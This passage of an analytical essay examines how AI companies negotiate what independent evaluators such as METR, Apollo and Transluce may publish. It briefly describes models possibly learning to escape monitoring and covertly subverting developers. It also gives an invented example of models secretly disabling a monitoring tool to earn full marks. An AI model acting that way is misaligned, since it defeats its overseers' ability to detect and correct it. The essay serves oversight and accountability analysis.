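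In the same announcement, the institute said it had tested another model before its release but did not name the model. The public learned more only later, from a trends report that combined two years of testing, as the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* explains. Pooled results like these can show how fast models are improving, but not whether a particular product did badly.

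The government has declined to tell Members of Parliament which models the institute tests. One member asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had done for Gemini 3. The minister replied on January 14 that the government gives no "running commentary" on this, for commercial and security reasons, and that the institute aims to publish results where it can (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). When asked whether the institute had assessed xAI's chatbot Grok before its launch, he again declined to say, giving much the same reasons in his reply of February 10 (Narayan, 2026, *Grok*).

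The commercial reason for secrecy is sound for an unreleased model, because rivals would learn from a confirmed test that a launch is near, but it is much weaker for Grok, which was already on the market. The security reason justifies withholding how the institute broke a model's safeguards, but hardly the fact that it had tried. Stephen Timms's committee at least knew which report to demand, but nobody in Parliament has been told whether a Grok evaluation exists.

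Companies are free to disclose information that ministers won't. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of their work with the institute, which suits a company whose tests went well or led to a fix it is proud of. Developers can also keep quiet, and the government will not reveal whether a silent one never submitted its model or submitted it and did badly.

This system has an advantage over a private evaluator subject to a publication veto. Ministers receive findings that the public doesn't, and the institute works with developers to fix weaknesses before criminals find them. When a flaw helps people make weapons, these steps matter more than publication. But the system protects the public only as far as officials act on the findings, and outsiders have little means of checking whether they do.

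### Testing without the company

Evaluators avoid all of these terms when they test a model that anyone can download, but METR has rarely published such tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models, up to September 2026. Only the three on DeepSeek and Qwen models, dated February to June 2025, had no company involvement.

No company could demand cuts to these reports, ask for a softer tone or withdraw from the evaluation. METR also had access that it lacked in the Hugging Face case, because a developer that has published a model's weights can't cut off access to it after something goes wrong. But no developer filled in an assurance checklist for METR, and it could test only what developers had chosen to release.

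Independent tests also strengthen the partnerships. METR has measured the time horizons of several Claude models on its own tasks, separately from its review of Anthropic's Risk Report. It could therefore tell Anthropic that the survey proved little and still agree, on other grounds, that the risk was low. Without such evidence, METR would have had to trust Anthropic's case or ask for more.

Public access to a model also limits how long a company can suppress a finding about what it can do. If OpenAI had stopped METR from publishing its time horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR or anyone else with similar tasks could have repeated the test once customers had the model. The delay would have been days or weeks, compared with the six years it took Betty Dong to publish.

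A released model reveals much less about what goes on inside the company that made it. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR raised the possibility that later models will misbehave less openly only because training has taught them to escape OpenAI's monitoring. It called this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", since an outsider would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. Only the company can grant that access, and it can attach any conditions on publication that the evaluator will accept. Some developers began promising such access in September 2026.

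## Publication terms for evaluators embedded in AI companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He also committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same commitment that day, according to the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Amodei said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Within days, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

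Neither phrase specifies who controls the evidence. An evaluator can control the wording of its conclusions and still have to cut the facts behind them. OpenAI's September statement allowed for this by saying that assessors should control their findings but companies should be able to protect sensitive information. OpenAI also wanted both sides to agree on scope and access before testing and to disclose methods and conflicts of interest.

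Control over evidence matters more for embedded evaluators than for people who test finished models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety testing organization Apollo Research, argues for embedding evaluators in AI companies. Testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. A model may do harm inside the company long before its release, and the risk depends as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. A clause on "non-public information" would therefore cover nearly everything in an embedded evaluator's report.

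Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September, signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A company can retaliate against an evaluator by ending its access. If the evaluator is embedded, the company can also fire the employees it relies on.

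The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed later that month, lists independent evaluation among four safety measures but doesn't explain how the reviews should work. The companies and the evaluators therefore had to negotiate their own terms in private.

### The October negotiations

Reuters reported in mid-October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. The companies worried that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators' staff would carry what they learned to rivals. One source said that, under precautions being discussed, company employees would watch the embedded teams at work and an evaluator embedded at one company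 could not work at another at the same time.

Both precautions would protect secrets, but they would also weaken the evaluation. An employee is less likely to speak frankly to an evaluator while a colleague watches. An evaluator that may work for only one company at a time can't easily compare companies, and it has more to lose if that company ends the arrangement.

Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators with whom it had an existing relationship that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information,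 and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

These replies confirm part of the story. A right to approve new firms' reports is editorial control, whatever terms Anthropic offered others. OpenAI's answer is a real change from June, when METR still needed its approval to publish a report on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a company can control a report without approving the full text if it can remove important passages. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. AI companies already use contracts of this kind with some evaluators.

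By October 8, one source said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Reuters had not yet published its story, so publication can't have caused the change, though Anthropic may have known that reporters were asking questions. Amodei's public pledge had also made strict control awkward to defend. The algorithm auditor Rumman Chowdhury doubted that better clauses would be enough. She told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access.

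### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story on NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

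Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require METR to remove information, but only in narrow categories that the two defined beforehand, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed.

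Defining the redaction categories in advance is an improvement because a company can't add a new one when it dislikes a finding. For the Frontier Risk Report, each company could choose its redactions after reading METR's draft. A category could still be broad enough to cover an unwelcome finding. Anthropic's announcement gives "compute or training information" as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, and many questions about an AI model's safety concern its training.

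METR's right to criticize a redaction also goes further than its earlier right to report that one had occurred. Anthropic would have to weigh the value of keeping a secret against the embarrassment of METR calling the redaction unjustified. This discourages unjustified redactions only if METR is willing to object, and it has set a high bar for objecting in the past.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that an information barrier also separates METR's six embedded staff from their METR colleagues. This addresses the concern about leaks to rivals without forbidding METR to work elsewhere, so METR could agree to assess OpenAI's models a month later.

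METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact and the evaluator may object publicly |
| Third | Like an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterward.

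Anthropic justifies the lower tier on the grounds that new evaluators still have to learn how its models work. Inexperienced reviewers do make mistakes, but Anthropic could point these out in comments on drafts. A lower-tier evaluator also writes its review knowing that Anthropic will then decide whether to promote it. Like the pollution auditors in Gujarat, it may expect leniency to bring in the next job, even if Anthropic would reward a critical review. A published rule, such as automatic promotion after one competent report, would reduce that pressure.

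Anthropic compared embedded evaluators with the bank examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Both have similar access, but a bank can't choose its examiners or set the conditions under which they report. Anthropic selects its evaluators, and Reuters reported that experts see this as a threat to the evaluators' independence.

### A report without most of its evidence

On November 5, METR published two documents about Anthropic that show how much a company can remove when it has a broad right to redact. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said this work began well before the embedded evaluators' work and was separate from it. It was done under older terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

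METR studied whether Anthropic was developing its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research. If AI systems speed up the building of their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let METR interview employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for much of the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

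METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

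METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop development from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This omission was especially important because readers who suspect, for example, that a shortage of computing power will slow development can't check how METR dealt with that possibility.

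METR wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them. Another team with the same data might have produced a noticeably different estimate.

McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

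The safety argument is serious, and it would apply equally to a report favorable to Anthropic. The commercial argument is also plausible, since the company was preparing that month to go public. But METR was trying to find out why development was accelerating, and Anthropic classed the reasons as confidential.

The narrower terms for embedded evaluators might not have produced a much fuller report. If the agreed categories include methods that would help competitors train models, they would cover most of the material that was cut. Under those terms, however, METR could say which cuts it considered unjustified.

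The public learned something unfavorable to Anthropic despite the redactions. The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compares the public and private versions of the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. It also wrote that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way.

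The consultant Brinsa (2026) compares Anthropic's public and private versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In public, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

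"Not yet by a factor of 2" is therefore true of the central estimate but misleading, because a reader would not guess that the estimate was so close to two or that Anthropic thought it might be higher. Outsiders could not have noticed this because they did not have both versions to compare. Readers of HireVue's press release could at least read the audit if they accepted the company's legal agreement.

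### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on November 16, with four organizations. Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. The nonprofit research lab Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect behavior such as deception. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run so far to use reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which develops ways to analyze what happens inside a model, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

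Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in some detail, so readers can compare them with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk teams, with three exclusions | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
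| Talking to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague working on the same risks | OpenAI selects the employees | OpenAI approves the researchers in advance |
| What the company may cut | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
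| Other limits on publishing | None reported | Information from conversations with employees needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | No results from models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator may say about cuts | Describe them and say whether they were justified | Explain how they affect its conclusions | Say whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

None of the three sets of terms in the table gives the company a veto over the whole report. Announcing the projects also makes it much harder to end one without the public noticing. Apollo has promised two reports and listed the claims it will test, which are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. Publishing this list is somewhat like registering a drug trial.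 If Apollo's second report omitted internal use, readers would know to ask about it.

Transluce has accepted the clearest gap in what an evaluator may publish. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will have access to at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but can publish results only about released models. If the internal model deceived its users in 10% of tests and the released one in 1%, Transluce could publish only the 1% figure. The clause protects a kind of information and would also block a reassuring result, so it passes the same test as a patent delay. But METR and Apollo both argue that some of the worst risks arise inside companies before release, and the clause blocks results about models at that stage. The announcement doesn't mention whether Transluce may publish the results later if OpenAI releases the model.

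Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, though it can also approach the committee directly. Dong could appeal only to university administrators and lawyers, none of whom could overrule her sponsor. The committee's members can act on findings the public never sees. But they belong to the same organization as OpenAI's executives, and Transluce's account includes no commitment that they will explain their decisions publicly.

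Transluce may ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions. Most statements of an evaluation's limits describe the access the evaluator had. A list of refusals can also show where the company didn't want the evaluator to look, although some refusals will have technical explanations. Transluce will document its conditions according to the AEF-1 standard, which should make its statement easier to compare with others.

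OpenAI receives Transluce's draft report "in advance of release", but Transluce's announcement doesn't specify how many days the company has to review it. Contracts for drug trials usually set a number of days. Without a limit, a dispute over redactions can delay publication. A delay of a few months matters for AI models because the company may have replaced the model by the time the report appears. METR proposed in October that developers should commit to timely publication.

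### An unfavorable finding under Apollo's terms

An invented example shows what Apollo's terms would allow it to publish. Suppose Apollo finds an exercise in OpenAI's training records in which models secretly switched off a monitoring tool and then earned full marks in 8% of attempts. An engineer tells Apollo that colleagues noticed the problem months ago and kept the exercise because removing it would have slowed training.

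Apollo first needs to receive the records. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". If OpenAI withheld these records, Apollo could report only that it had been unable to assess a question.

Using the records, Apollo concludes that training did reward subversion, which contradicts the first of the four claims. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove this conclusion merely because it is unfavorable. But the design of the exercise and the 8% figure are confidential, and Apollo's terms expressly allow OpenAI to request the redaction of evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI would have a reasonable justification, since a full description could reveal to competitors how it trains models and to hackers how to disable the tool.

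Different rules apply to the engineer's account. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If Apollo finds a dated message in which the team discusses the problem, it no longer needs the attestation, although OpenAI could ask it to redact the message. If there is no message and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

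| What Apollo knows | What the public reads if OpenAI uses all its rights |
|---|---|
| Training rewarded subversion | Training rewarded subversion |
| Models switched off a monitoring tool in 8% of attempts at one exercise | Apollo removed evidence for this conclusion, and an explanation of how that affects the reader's ability to judge it |
| An engineer said that the team knew and kept the exercise | OpenAI declined to attest to information from an employee, and an explanation of how that limits the conclusions |

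The public would learn that something went wrong, but not how often or whether OpenAI had known. That is still much more than it would learn from a vetoed report. If OpenAI then described the problem as a rare bug that it had fixed promptly, Apollo could repeat its conclusion but could not cite the 8% or the engineer's account in reply. A clause like the one ESOMAR and WAPOR recommend to pollsters would help by letting the evaluator publish the redacted evidence on any point that the company publicly disputed, except where the details were dangerous.

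The ban on redacting a finding because it is unfavorable is hard to enforce when the same information is also confidential. OpenAI could leave every conclusion in place and remove only the figures that support the worrying ones, and confidentiality would be a valid reason for each cut. Readers would have reason to suspect this if the favorable sections of Apollo's two reports were full of numbers and the unfavorable sections had none.

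The attestation rule helps keep evaluators from publishing false statements, since employees repeat rumors, misremember dates and know only part of what their company does. Checking a statement with the company is good practice. But a journalist can still publish a story that the company refuses to confirm, whereas Apollo can publish only the fact that the company refused.

The rule may also discourage employees from talking. To obtain an attestation, Apollo must tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed. OpenAI has chosen the people Apollo may speak to, so it might be able to work out who told Apollo, even without a name. An employee who expects this may stick to safe subjects. METR's October proposal to let evaluators interview staff privately would help only if the company couldn't use the publication process to trace statements back to the staff who made them.

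Readers can learn something from a refused attestation because they know that Apollo asked for one, as with a registered trial that never appears in a journal. A refusal isn't always a bad sign, since OpenAI may decline because the employee was wrong or because its lawyers dislike formal statements. A refusal would be revealing if OpenAI attested to most requests, but readers could infer little from it if OpenAI refused nearly all of them. Apollo's limits statement would therefore be more useful if it included a count of requests and refusals.

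### Payment and commercial ties

Transluce, like METR, takes no fee. For the pilot, OpenAI covers only the computing costs, devices and a temporary workspace.

Anthropic's first announced partner for embedded evaluation is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, which will test models and their safeguards (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

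Anthropic will pay Accenture itself, although it said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Pooled funding would resemble the central fund that paid Gujarat's auditors in the reformed system. Anthropic's October announcement also required evaluators to be independent, so they should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture could survive losing one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a harsh report on a leading model might hurt those sales. Marc Warner, the chief executive of Faculty, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only "if people can trust what they report". As a new evaluator, Faculty would also fall under the approval right that Anthropic described to Reuters, unless its contract has different terms. The sponsor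 would then both pay Faculty and hold a veto over what it publishes, the arrangement with the weakest protection against a favorable bias.

Goodfire is the least clearly independent of OpenAI's four evaluators. OpenAI said its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work and will use it to make safety improvements. Goodfire will publish what it learns as the collaboration progresses, but unlike Apollo, it has not promised to report on particular claims. Mowshowitz thinks it "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work". He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's interest in buying it still makes their relationship unusual. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it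 as an outside check.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Mowshowitz welcomed the four agreements because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to sign, but he concluded that they do not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. The accord is much easier to satisfy than the pledge because it didn't define independent evaluation. Transluce's announcement also describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

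Mother Jones made similar criticisms, adding that OpenAI approves the members of the research teams in many cases and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine disclosed that its parent organization is suing OpenAI. The evaluators' accounts support most of the specific points. Transluce confirms that OpenAI must approve its embedded staff and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would check the people it lets into its systems, but OpenAI could reject a known critic for "conflicts of interest". Transluce's announcement promises to report refusals of access, but not rejections of staff.

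The assessment's scope is also narrower than METR wanted. In October METR wrote that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to a company's code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal. METR will set its own priorities and choose which searches and experiments to run, but only within the single training run and the access that OpenAI agrees to. It could therefore give a reliable account of that run without learning whether others had worse problems. Mother Jones' complaint that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation is fair about scope.

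OpenAI argues that access should depend on "what each evaluation needs". Its announcement lists source code, versions of models saved during training, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the researchers responsible. That is far more than METR had when it tested GPT-4, and it meets Apollo's September objection to testing only the final version of a model. Apollo signed even though its other demand, for access equivalent to an employee's, remains unmet.

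Transluce treats its six weeks at OpenAI as a first step. The two organizations intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't finalized the details. Transluce's staff will start work at OpenAI in early December, so they will negotiate the next agreement around the time they write the report on the first assessment.
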